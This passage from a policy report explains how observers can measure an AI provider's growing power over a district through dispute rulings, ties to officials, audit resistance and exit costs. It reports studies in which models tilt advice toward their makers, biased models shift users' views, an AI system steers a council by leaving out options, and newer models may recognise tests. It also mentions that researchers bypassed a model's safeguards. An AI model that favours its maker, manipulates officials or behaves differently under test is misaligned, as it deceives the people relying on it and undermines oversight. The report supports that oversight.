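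If Evans is right, the losing party in the United States could refuse to pay such an award, and the winner would have little recourse. But in the district, the company runs the payment accounts and the land register, so it can itself transfer the money or change the land entry. Legal doubts about AI awards therefore protect the loser much less there.

### Measuring who decides

A provider's records show only the disputes that reached it. To find out about the others, researchers can use a legal-needs survey, which asks a random sample of people which legal problems they have had recently, including any they took to nobody, and what they did about each one. The answers give the share of all disputes that people took to the provider, to elders, to a court or nowhere.

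One person's impression of how a community settles disputes is a poor substitute for a survey. In interviews by the World Justice Project, an organisation that studies the rule of law, one Afghan said that people in their community tried to solve 80% of disputes through jirgas, or councils of elders. That may be a fair guess, but it would take a survey to show whether the neighbours agreed and how many disputes never reached the elders.

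Observers should also record what each dispute is about and report separately the share concerning land, marriage, inheritance or violence. These disputes fall outside the company's own business, unlike complaints about a failed payment, which it has to answer anyway. Use by people who are not customers is another warning sign, because a woman with no account who asks the system to decide her inheritance is treating it as a public authority.

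Compliance is harder to establish. The observer should ask both sides what happened and, in a land case, visit the field after the next planting season. The losers' reasons are also worth recording, since a family that was about to give up the field anyway was not obeying the ruling.

A final warning sign is that police and officials act on the company's decisions. The company cannot enforce these decisions itself, but it gains that power if a constable evicts a family because its system ruled against them. The state keeps control if the constable waits for a magistrate to confirm the ruling.

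Counts of chatbot queries can't replace these measures, as an invented example shows. Two districts each have 50,000 adults. In each, researchers survey 2,000 adults and find 400 who had a dispute last year, no two in the same dispute. The company's chatbot received 30,000 messages about disputes in the northern district but only 3,000 in the southern one.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about disputes in the whole district | 30,000 | 3,000 |
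| People in the survey who had a dispute | 400 | 400 |
| Those who used the system for it | 120 | 60 |
| Cases in which the system gave a ruling | 4 | 60 |
| Cases in which the loser obeyed | 2 | 51 |
| Obeyed rulings as a share of all disputes | 0.5% | 13% |

People in the north have conversations of about ten messages with the chatbot, and nearly all of them want information or advice. In the south, each user sends two messages, a claim and a reply to the other side's account, and then receives a ruling. The northern chatbot gets ten times as many messages, but the southern system settles about 25 times as many disputes.

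The southern figures would be even more worrying if 45 of the 60 rulings concerned land, family or violence, and if 20 of the losing parties had no account with the company. They would be less worrying if most of the rulings were about mistaken payments.

Whitehead reports that workplace disputes made up 37% of the queries to My AI Lawyer. This is useful evidence of what worries its users, but not of what share of South Africa's workplace disputes reached the chatbot or whether any employer did anything differently as a result.

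Few rulings, like few sanctions, may mean that people already obey. Once a family knows how the system decides boundary disputes, it may not bother to bring a weak claim. Grasse and colleagues think that Taliban courts reduced disputes partly in this way. The survey should ask people whether they dropped a claim, and who they expected to rule against them.

### A public good, and the right to appeal

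A forum that people trust and can afford is valuable, and an observer who treats every popular forum as a threat will raise many false alarms. Few people would sue over a $20 purchase, so most of eBay's cases would have gone unresolved without its dispute process. The AAA expects its AI arbitrator to shorten cases from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In the district, where the magistrate comes a few times a year, a ruling within a week could prevent a fight. Even the Taliban's courts, though brutal, seem to have reduced violence over land.

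Private forums don't necessarily weaken state courts. The United States Institute of Peace disputes the common assumption that Afghanistan's state courts and customary forums simply compete. It observes that Afghans settled disputes more regularly before the wars, when the state courts had even less money. It blames insecurity and local commanders, whose power did not come from the community, for undermining the customary forums. This suggests checking who can replace or overrule the people who decide cases, as well as how many cases they hear. If only one company keeps the register, villagers can't switch to another, even if they can choose different elders.

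The right to appeal to a state court can address much of this concern, because the state then makes the final decision. South African judges have been especially firm about this. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) discusses *FJL v TGO*, a July 2026 judgment in a family case, in which Justice Ingrid Opperman found that a lower judge's ruling cited a non-existent case, probably because of AI. She made no finding on whether the judge had used AI, but wrote that judicial authority must remain human and that a decision truly made by a machine would breach the constitutional right to a fair hearing.

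That right does not cover private arbitration, but Milo expects South African courts to set aside an award if the arbitrator left the decision to an AI tool without the parties' agreement. A court in Quebec reportedly did so in a case that came to light in April 2026. Milo accepts that parties who understand what they are agreeing to can give AI a larger role.

A right of appeal can be narrow, however. American courts can overturn an arbitration award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, misbehaved or was biased, but they generally cannot examine his reasoning, as the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, partly because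 the sum at stake was below the court's $75,000 threshold. Most disputes in the district would involve far smaller sums.

The observer should count how many people appealed the provider's decisions to a magistrate, how many won, and how long they waited. This count should exclude appeals within the provider's own system, like those within the Taliban's. A low number of appeals could mean that people were satisfied, but it could also mean that they could not afford the journey or feared losing their accounts.

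Cases where the magistrate and the company disagree are the most informative. Suppose the company awards a field to one family and the magistrate then awards it to the other. An observer can return a month later to see which family is farming the field and whose name is in the register. If the company has corrected the entry, its forum is subordinate to the court, however many disputes it hears. If the old entry remains and the neighbours follow it, the magistrate's ruling has had no effect.

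## Cultivation of local officials

A magistrate's ruling against the company has little effect if the district officer and the police choose not to enforce it, so the company has a reason to stay on good terms with both. But any firm with a public contract deals with officials, and an outside observer has to distinguish these ordinary relations from cultivation, the fifth sign.

A company builds a following among officials when they personally stand to lose something if it does badly. In ordinary government relations, by contrast, a company argues its case to an office, for example by asking a ministry to change a rule, and other people can hear the argument and answer it. A company can build a following without anyone breaking the law. An official who hopes for a job there may go easy on the company without either side mentioning the job.

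### What a provider can offer

A well-paid job can influence many more people than the one who gets it. If ten officials hope to become the company's regional manager, all ten have a reason not to offend the company, which pays only one salary. Consulting work can have the same effect, and officials can sometimes take it without leaving their posts.

Training and free credits, which let an office use the AI system without paying, cost the company little. An office that builds its routines around free credits may find it hard to refuse the company's requests when the credits are about to run out. Trips to conferences are a more personal benefit, especially if the company chooses who goes.

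The company could also help with campaigns, for example by translating a candidate's leaflets or sending the candidate's messages to everyone with a payment account. Gangs deal with candidates too, and elections are one of the activities on Lessing's scale.

Running public services gives the company two further ways to win influence over officials. It could make one official look effective by clearing the backlog of land claims in her ward just before an election. It could also give an official selective access to information, such as which residents have complained about him or who pays his rival's bills. The payment records include the official's own transactions, so he may worry about what the company could reveal, even if it never threatens him.

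### The Uber Files

Outsiders rarely see how a company courts officials, but the Uber Files leak exposed Uber's efforts in detail. The Guardian obtained 124,000 internal records from 2013 to 2017, including texts, emails and invoices. It shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 42 other media partners, which published their findings in July 2022. ICIJ's *About the Uber Files investigation* says the records show how lobbyists courted leaders to influence legislation and help the company avoid taxes.

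Uber spent $90 million a year on lobbying and public relations, according to Mediapart. Emmanuel Macron, then a French minister, told Uber's chief executive that he would reform laws in the company's favour. City A.M.'s *Sorry again* reports that the two men met at least four times and that Macron signed a decree relaxing the licensing requirements for Uber drivers. In all, about 20 ministers and at least seven national leaders met with the company, according to Shomrim's *Uber’s Global Strategy*.

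Uber also hired people who knew officials. ICIJ reports that veterans of Barack Obama's election campaigns worked to get the company access to leaders in several countries. Neelie Kroes, the European Union's digital commissioner, was in talks to join Uber before her term ended, and Mediapart reports that she later lobbied for it in secret. The records show that Uber offered her $200,000 to chair a board, and that its executives worried she would become a symbol of the "revolving door" between government and business. Kroes told ICIJ that she had no formal or informal role at Uber before the end of the waiting period for former commissioners.

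Axios' *Leaked Uber files detail how politicians helped ride-sharing giant's global rise* (2022) reports that an Uber spokesperson acknowledged past "mistakes" but said the company had changed under Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017. Macron responded with a vulgar dismissal, according to ICIJ's *Uber Files sparks street protests, calls to investigate politicians*.

The leak is strong evidence of what Uber tried to do, but weaker evidence of what its lobbying achieved. Macron might have signed the same decree without any meetings if he already wanted to open up the taxi trade. Uber was also trying to enter markets, not to govern, and regulators could still penalize it despite its contacts, as the Dutch fine over automatic deactivations shows. But a company in a weak state would need far fewer allies. In the district, it would only have to win over one officer, one magistrate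 and a few police.

The case also shows how little outsiders can see of a company's dealings with officials. The public could read the decree once Macron had signed it, but learned of his promise to Uber's chief executive from private messages.

### Who writes the options

A company whose system helps officials draft decisions can influence them without offering favours. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares a politician who uses a commercial AI system to an employer who delegates work to an agent. The agent knows things the employer does not and may have different interests. If a district officer asks the system for three ways to deal with an expiring land contract, he may never learn about other options.

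Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, include this kind of influence in a broader account of how people could lose control of collective decisions. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The paper's central concept is the decisive coalition, which *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) defines as a group that can impose its preference between any two options whenever all its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

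Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many of their members are human. They also identify three pathways by which AI can reduce human control:

- Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power of their own.
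- AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose the district has a five-member council that decides by majority vote. Any three members can pass a measure, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how the metrics change under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Votes in each | Coalitions that include the system |
|---|---|---|---|
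| Five councillors vote | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Two seats lapse because the system does their work (disenfranchisement) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The system takes one of the five seats (enfranchisement) | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Five councillors vote on options that the system lists (agenda control) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| The system decides everything alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A council where one human decides everything also fits that definition, so an observer needs to know who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

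Agenda control does not show up in the table, because its row is identical to the first one. To detect it, the observer has to consider the options that the council could have voted on. If councillors can vote only on what the system lists, passing an unlisted option takes three councillors and the system, so the system belongs to all ten minimal coalitions.

For example, the council could renew the company's land contract for five years, renew it for ten, or hire a clerk to take over the register. Three councillors like the clerk best and the ten-year contract least. The fourth prefers five years, then the clerk, then ten years. The fifth prefers ten years, then five, then the clerk. If all three options are on the list, the clerk beats the five-year contract by three votes to two and the ten-year contract by four to one.

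Suppose the system's draft leaves out the clerk, and the council chooses a five-year contract over a ten-year one by four votes to one. Every councillor has voted freely, and someone reading the minutes might conclude that the council stood up to the company by refusing the longer contract. But a majority would have preferred not to renew at all.

A better voting rule cannot completely solve this problem. The 2022 paper links it to Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. In the setting it studies, a group can prevent agenda manipulation only by accepting either a dictator or a rule that can override a preference all members share. A simpler safeguard is to let any councillor add an option, but this works only if someone thinks of the missing option.

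People who write with an AI assistant may not notice how it influences them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about essays they had just written with an AI assistant and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. The researchers had made the assistant favour one side of a debate about social media. Writers often began judging its suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on what they had read. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could edit everything.

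People do not always edit AI-written text, even when they are free to. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until they reflected their own opinions. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, though some of the others may have already reflected their opinions.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles. If a council rejected 20 of the system's first 100 recommendations but only 2 of the latest 100, it may have stopped checking them, or the system may have improved. An observer could give some recent cases to experienced officials who haven't seen the system's advice. If their conclusions often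 differ from that advice, the council probably isn't checking carefully.

### How far AI can shift views

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a council's work. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans acted as a city mayor and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with an AI model and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the models to favour liberal or conservative positions.

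Democrats who talked to a conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. The model, GPT-3.5, is now old, and the participants had no constituents to answer to.

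In larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. A conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

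Tailoring the argument to the individual made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. This is mildly reassuring about the persuasive power of a company that holds detailed records on officials. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. With the most persuasive methods, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

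In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models asked participants to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If officials respond similarly, a provider's system may be better at getting officials who already support it to act than at persuading its critics.

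Researchers paid the participants for their attention, and most of these experiments used models that the researchers had told to persuade or had deliberately biased. A council also debates its decisions, and its members know the district. But officials may use the same system every day for years, and none of these experiments measured the effect of such long use.

Warning officials that an AI assistant is biased may not stop it from influencing their views. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested biased text, and their views moved towards the position the text favoured. Warnings before or after the task did not prevent this, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

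AI advice can also make decisions more alike without pushing them in a direction anyone chose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people completed tasks such as investing money and judging public policies. Although the AI system's advice was sympathetic to people's first inclinations, it pulled their decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If twenty districts that use the same system adopt similar bylaws, the company may not have planned it.

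### Measuring ties and favours

An observer should start by listing the officials who can award the company a contract, inspect it, enforce its decisions or overrule it. The first measure is the share of these officials with a financial or career tie to the company, such as a consultancy, a paid trip or a close relative on its staff. The list should include officials who left office in the past few years, because many of the rewards come afterward.

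The second measure is the share of the company's public contracts, by value, that it won without competition. The observer should compare this with the share for other suppliers. If 80% of the company's contracts had no rival bidder, but 75% of all contracts in the district also had none, the company may not have received special treatment.

An observer should list every rule change that affected the company, including those that hurt it, and find out who wrote the first draft of each. Wording that matches the company's proposal used to be good evidence that its lobbyists had supplied the text. It is weaker evidence if officials draft everything with the company's AI system, since the system may produce similar wording for anyone who asks. The officials' instructions to the system and the earlier drafts would help show who had the idea.

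How officials behave when a national regulator challenges the company is especially informative. Suppose 40 officials have some power over the company and 10 of them have ties to it. When the regulator proposes an inspection, 8 of those 10 (80%) sign a letter opposing it, compared with 9 of the other 30 (30%). The company may have hired people who already liked it, but if 6 of the 8 supported inspections before they acquired their ties, it is more likely that the ties changed their position.

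### Testing for tilted advice

An observer can test whether the company's system favours its maker by asking it matched questions that differ only in the company's name. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this method on leading AI models in *Value Leakage*. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic than in another company. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

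Another test shows how a system can tilt advice without recommending anything. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an offer from Anthropic, while most of the other models almost never did.

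*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It scored how favourable each answer was, adjusting for the seriousness of the story and the model's general tone. A score of 0 means that a company's models treat it like any other, and 1 means that they are entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the rest. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant bias.

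Finke and Casper's possible explanations closely resemble the three versions of the motive in the district: deliberate training, an accident of training, or a goal the models developed themselves. The experiment cannot distinguish between these. At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising tests.

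A system can also favour its maker while doing technical work. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming tasks that several companies' online services could handle. Six of the ten models with ties to one of those companies chose its services significantly more often than unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects, the gap reached 39.2 points. If the ministry used the company's system to build its own land register, it might come to rely on the company's other services.

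In the district, the observer could ask the company's AI system whether the council should renew a land-records contract, naming the company in one version of the question and a rival in the other, and keeping all other facts the same. The company might be the better supplier, so the observer should put the same questions to an AI system whose maker has no stake in the contract. The table gives invented results.

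| Who holds the contract | Company's system recommends renewal | Unrelated system recommends renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 70% | 58% |
| A rival | 50% | 50% |
| Difference | 20 points | 8 points |

The unrelated system also prefers the company, by 8 points, so the estimated tilt is 20 − 8 = 12 points. If each percentage comes from 1,000 separate answers, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the tilt is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 answers each, the margin is about 14 points, and the tilt could easily be due to chance. The observer should use several wordings of the question, since a tilt that appears in only one may result from that wording.

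The observer should also record how often each system mentions other options, such as a public clerk. A system that recommends renewal no more often than its rivals could still control the agenda by leaving the clerk out.

Officials may be able to reduce some kinds of bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for a comparison table stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except when the product was harmful. But a table would still mislead the council if it left out the public clerk as an option.

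### Officials who need the help

Officials in poor districts often need training and tools. A district officer with no staff may have to answer hundreds of letters a month, and an AI system that drafts the replies could help residents as well as the officer. AI companies offer such help openly, as Anthropic does in its agreement with Rwanda, and a government may have asked for it.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) observes that public agencies are adopting LLMs to do more with fewer resources. It warns that buying them can create an imbalance of power between an agency and its supplier, especially if the agency has little technical capacity. It recommends that agencies be able to run the models locally. A provider may therefore be cultivating officials even when their office needs the help, and the poorest offices may be the easiest to cultivate.

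Who receives a company's help can help show whether it wants better administration or influence over officials. A company that wants better administration would train the clerks who do the work, including those in offices with no power over its contracts. If it trains only the land officer and the magistrate, it is more likely to be seeking influence. The same is true if its courses teach skills that officials couldn't use with a rival's system, or if the benefits belong to the official rather than the office. For example, a consultancy that begins the day after an official leaves is more suspicious than a laptop that stays with the office.

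The company's reaction to an unfavourable decision is even more revealing. Suppose the district officer refuses to extend the land contract. If his office keeps its free credits and his clerk still gets a place on the next course, the help did not depend on his loyalty. If the credits stop and the backlog of claims in his area starts to grow, other officials will conclude that the help does depend on loyalty, even if the company gives a technical reason for both changes.

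## Resistance to audit and exit

A district officer who loses his free credits after refusing a contract may want to know what the company's system has been doing with the land records, which requires an audit. He may also want to know whether the district could manage without the company. That depends on the exit cost, meaning the money, time and service that a user or government loses by leaving. If a provider resists audit and raises the exit cost, people can neither prove wrongdoing nor afford to leave.

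### What an auditor needs

Suppose the officer asks an auditor to check whether the company applies its planting rule equally to every family. The auditor would need:

- documents, including the contract and the instructions that the company gave the system
- logs of past decisions, with dates and reasons
- access to the system, to try invented cases such as two identical families, one of them the chief's
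- interviews with staff, who know whether anyone overrides the system
- freedom to publish the findings without the company's approval

An auditor who gets only some of the evidence can easily reach the wrong conclusion. If the logs show no suspension of a chief, the company may have exempted chiefs in writing, an employee may be quietly cancelling their suspensions, or no chief may have planted a disputed field. The documents could rule out only the written exemption. Tests can also mislead, because an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test.

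### How providers resist

A flat refusal is easy to document, so a provider that wants to avoid an audit may do better to delay. After six months without an answer, the auditor has learned nothing, yet the provider can still say it is considering the request. The provider can also agree to an audit but limit its scope, for example by opening last month's logs when the complaint is about last year's. Or it can accept an audit on the condition that it chooses the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

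A more hostile form of resistance is to sue critics. In 2023 the social media platform X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, but a small organisation in a weak state might have given up before a judgment. A company can also withdraw the tools that outsiders use to study it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track posts on Facebook. Meta offered a replacement, but most news organisations could not use it.

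X's dispute with the European Union is the best-documented case of resistance to researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million in the first such decision under the law (AP, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). Besides restrictions on researchers' access to data, the fine covered a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users and an advertising archive that Pingen (2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*) describes as opaque and unreliable.

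Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X set restrictive eligibility rules for researchers, delayed its reviews of their applications and imposed tight quotas, rather than simply refusing requests. It also blocked scraping, the automatic collection of public posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to study "systemic risks", a phrase X interpreted narrowly. X had few staff to handle requests. This may have been to save money rather than to obstruct researchers, but applicants face the same delay in either case.

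X's owner, Elon Musk, responded to the fine by closing the Commission's advertising account, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. This may have been retaliation, but it did little harm, because the Commission had stopped buying advertisements on X two years earlier. If the company in the district closed the payment account of an officer who ordered an audit, the officer would suffer much more harm.

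In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised researchers free access to public data and faster screening, and agreed to stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

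X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit the results of an external audit. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the Commission's acceptance does not guarantee access, and that researchers need rules they have tested themselves. They could start by applying for data after the deadline and recording what they receive.

X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case, its second intervention in three months on behalf of one of Musk's companies. An auditor who challenges a foreign provider may therefore also have to face the provider's home government.

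If X keeps to the timetable, it will have changed its practices about three years after the investigation began, even though the EU had a detailed law, specialist staff and the power to fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This part of the dispute concerned only public data. In July 2025 the Commission adopted separate rules that let researchers approved by a national regulator access platforms' internal data, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. An auditor in the district would need internal data from the start, because the suspension logs are not public.

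The same law is beginning to cover AI services. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, so OpenAI will have audit and data-access duties in Europe. OpenAI does not have to extend them to countries without such a law.

### What it costs to leave

An audit that finds serious problems may change little if the government cannot afford to act on it. Suppose a health ministry pays an AI company $5 million a year to run patient records and triage. Another supplier would do the same work for $3.8 million, saving the ministry $1.2 million a year. The table gives invented costs for switching suppliers.

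| Part of the exit cost | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exporting, converting and checking patient records | $0.8 million |
| Retraining | Teaching nurses and clerks the new system | $0.6 million |
| Replacement systems | New software and connections to clinic equipment | $1.5 million |
| Contract penalty | Ending the contract early | $0.7 million |
| Service lost meanwhile | 20,000 missed consultations, valued at $20 each | $0.4 million |
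| Total | | $4.0 million |

A simple rule is that the ministry should leave if the yearly gain, multiplied by the number of years it would still need the service, exceeds the exit cost. Over five more years it would gain $6 million, which is more than the $4 million exit cost, so it should leave. If it needs the service for only three, the gain is $3.6 million and it should stay. The break-even point is 4.0 ÷ 1.2, or about three years and four months.

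The same figures give a rough measure of the company's power over the ministry. Over five years, an exit cost of $4 million is $800,000 a year. The company can charge up to that much more than its rival before the ministry gains by leaving. The company could also use this margin to impose conditions, such as matching its rival's price but demanding that clinics turn away patients with suspended payment accounts. If the ministry thought this did less than $800,000 of harm a year, it would be better off giving in.

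A minister may give in sooner than the ministry should. One who expects to leave office in two years will see only $2.4 million in savings but will take the blame for every missed consultation. The rule also leaves out the risk that a move will go wrong. If there is a one-in-four chance of a failure that costs another $2 million, the expected exit cost rises to $4.5 million, and the ministry needs three years and nine months to break even. The harm from a missed consultation is even less certain, since most patients would recover anyway and a few might die. An observer should report the number of missed consultations separately so readers can judge the harm themselves.

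Leaving a provider can also hurt individuals. A trader who closes her payment account may lose years of sales records that a lender would accept as proof of her income. Her losses are small compared with the ministry's, but she may have no savings to cover them.

### How each added service raises the cost

Exit costs can rise faster than the number of services, because services that share data have to be reconnected after a move. Suppose each service costs $4 million to replace, and each connection between two services costs another $1 million to rebuild. With n services, there are n(n − 1)/2 connections, so the cost in millions is

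4n + n(n − 1)/2

The results below assume that the ministry would save $1.2 million a year on each service and expects to need them all for four more years.

| Services | Connections | Exit cost | Four years' savings | Worth leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $4 million | $4.8 million | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | $9 million | $9.6 million | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | $15 million | $14.4 million | No |
| 4 | 6 | $22 million | $19.2 million | No |

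The third service locks the ministry in, even though its price and quality are the same as the others'. The ministry can't easily leave by moving one service at a time, either. Moving one would cost $4 million, plus $2 million to connect it to the remaining two, and would save only $4.8 million. Moving all three in turn would cost $18 million, because the ministry would have to rebuild each connection twice.

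Some costs are shared. One training course might cover three new systems, and a single export might contain all the data. If these savings were larger than the cost of the connections, adding services would make leaving relatively cheaper. An observer should therefore ask for separate cost estimates for leaving one service and for leaving them all.

### The European Union's switching rules

The EU has tried to reduce these costs through its Data Act, which was adopted in 2023 and has applied to cloud providers since September 2025. Under the Act as adopted, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that the 30-day deadline is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

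Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider. After that, it cannot charge for switching. Providers that rent out basic computing capacity must help the customer get comparable results on the new service. Other providers must let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format.

These rules would reduce only part of the health ministry's $4 million. They do not abolish penalties for ending a contract early, and the ministry would still have to retrain its staff and pay for the new system. The rules also have exemptions for services built mainly for one customer, and a national health system might well be such a service.

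A weak state could copy the EU's Data Act but would find it hard to enforce. A cloud provider that defies the EU risks losing a market of about 450 million people. Suppose the AI company earns $1 million a year in profit from the health ministry. If the ministry demands free switching, the company may prefer to give up that profit rather than set a precedent for its other customers. But if the company leaves, the ministry must bear most of the exit cost at once and without time to prepare, so its threat is weaker than the company's.

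The ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. At that point it could ask for regular copies of its data, a limit on penalties, and help if it later decides to leave. A donor who pays for the system could insist on the same terms, and several small countries could negotiate together.

Rich governments also depend on foreign suppliers. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official estimates that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from other countries. Some governments have begun to leave these suppliers, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure. But under a law the European Commission proposed in June 2026, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European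 sovereignty standard.

Cost is one reason for this caution. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of British organisations said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty. A customer that stays with a foreign supplier for these reasons has chosen to stay, and the supplier may have done nothing to stop it from leaving.

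### The suspension of June 2026

The suspension of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 was an unplanned test of what happens when an AI service stops. The company describes the suspension in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

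On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order took effect immediately, and Americans lost access too.

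American organisations were the first to regain access to a model. On 26 June the government allowed what Fortune (2026) describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer, because Anthropic still had to restore access there.

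British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan. It is unclear which hospitals used the model or what for. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously and that there was no ready alternative.

The suspension of Fable 5 is weak evidence of what would happen if a clinic lost a system it had used for five years. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a hospital could have gone back to whichever one it had used the week before.

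An outage can reveal how much the district depends on the company's system, which market share would not show. If the system failed for a week, an observer could count the patients the clinics still treated, check whether traders could still sell, and measure how long people took to find an alternative. Even a short outage is informative if some work stops completely.

The June suspension also shows that a provider may not be the one who decides whether to withdraw its service. Anthropic did not want to cut off its customers, and according to Birchall those abroad had no appeal against the order. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concludes that a foreign "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical. The company in the district could be in the same position if it relied on a model from one country and a cloud service in another. Its own government or the government of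 either supplier's country might interrupt the service, so an observer should find out where the company, the model developer and the cloud provider are based.

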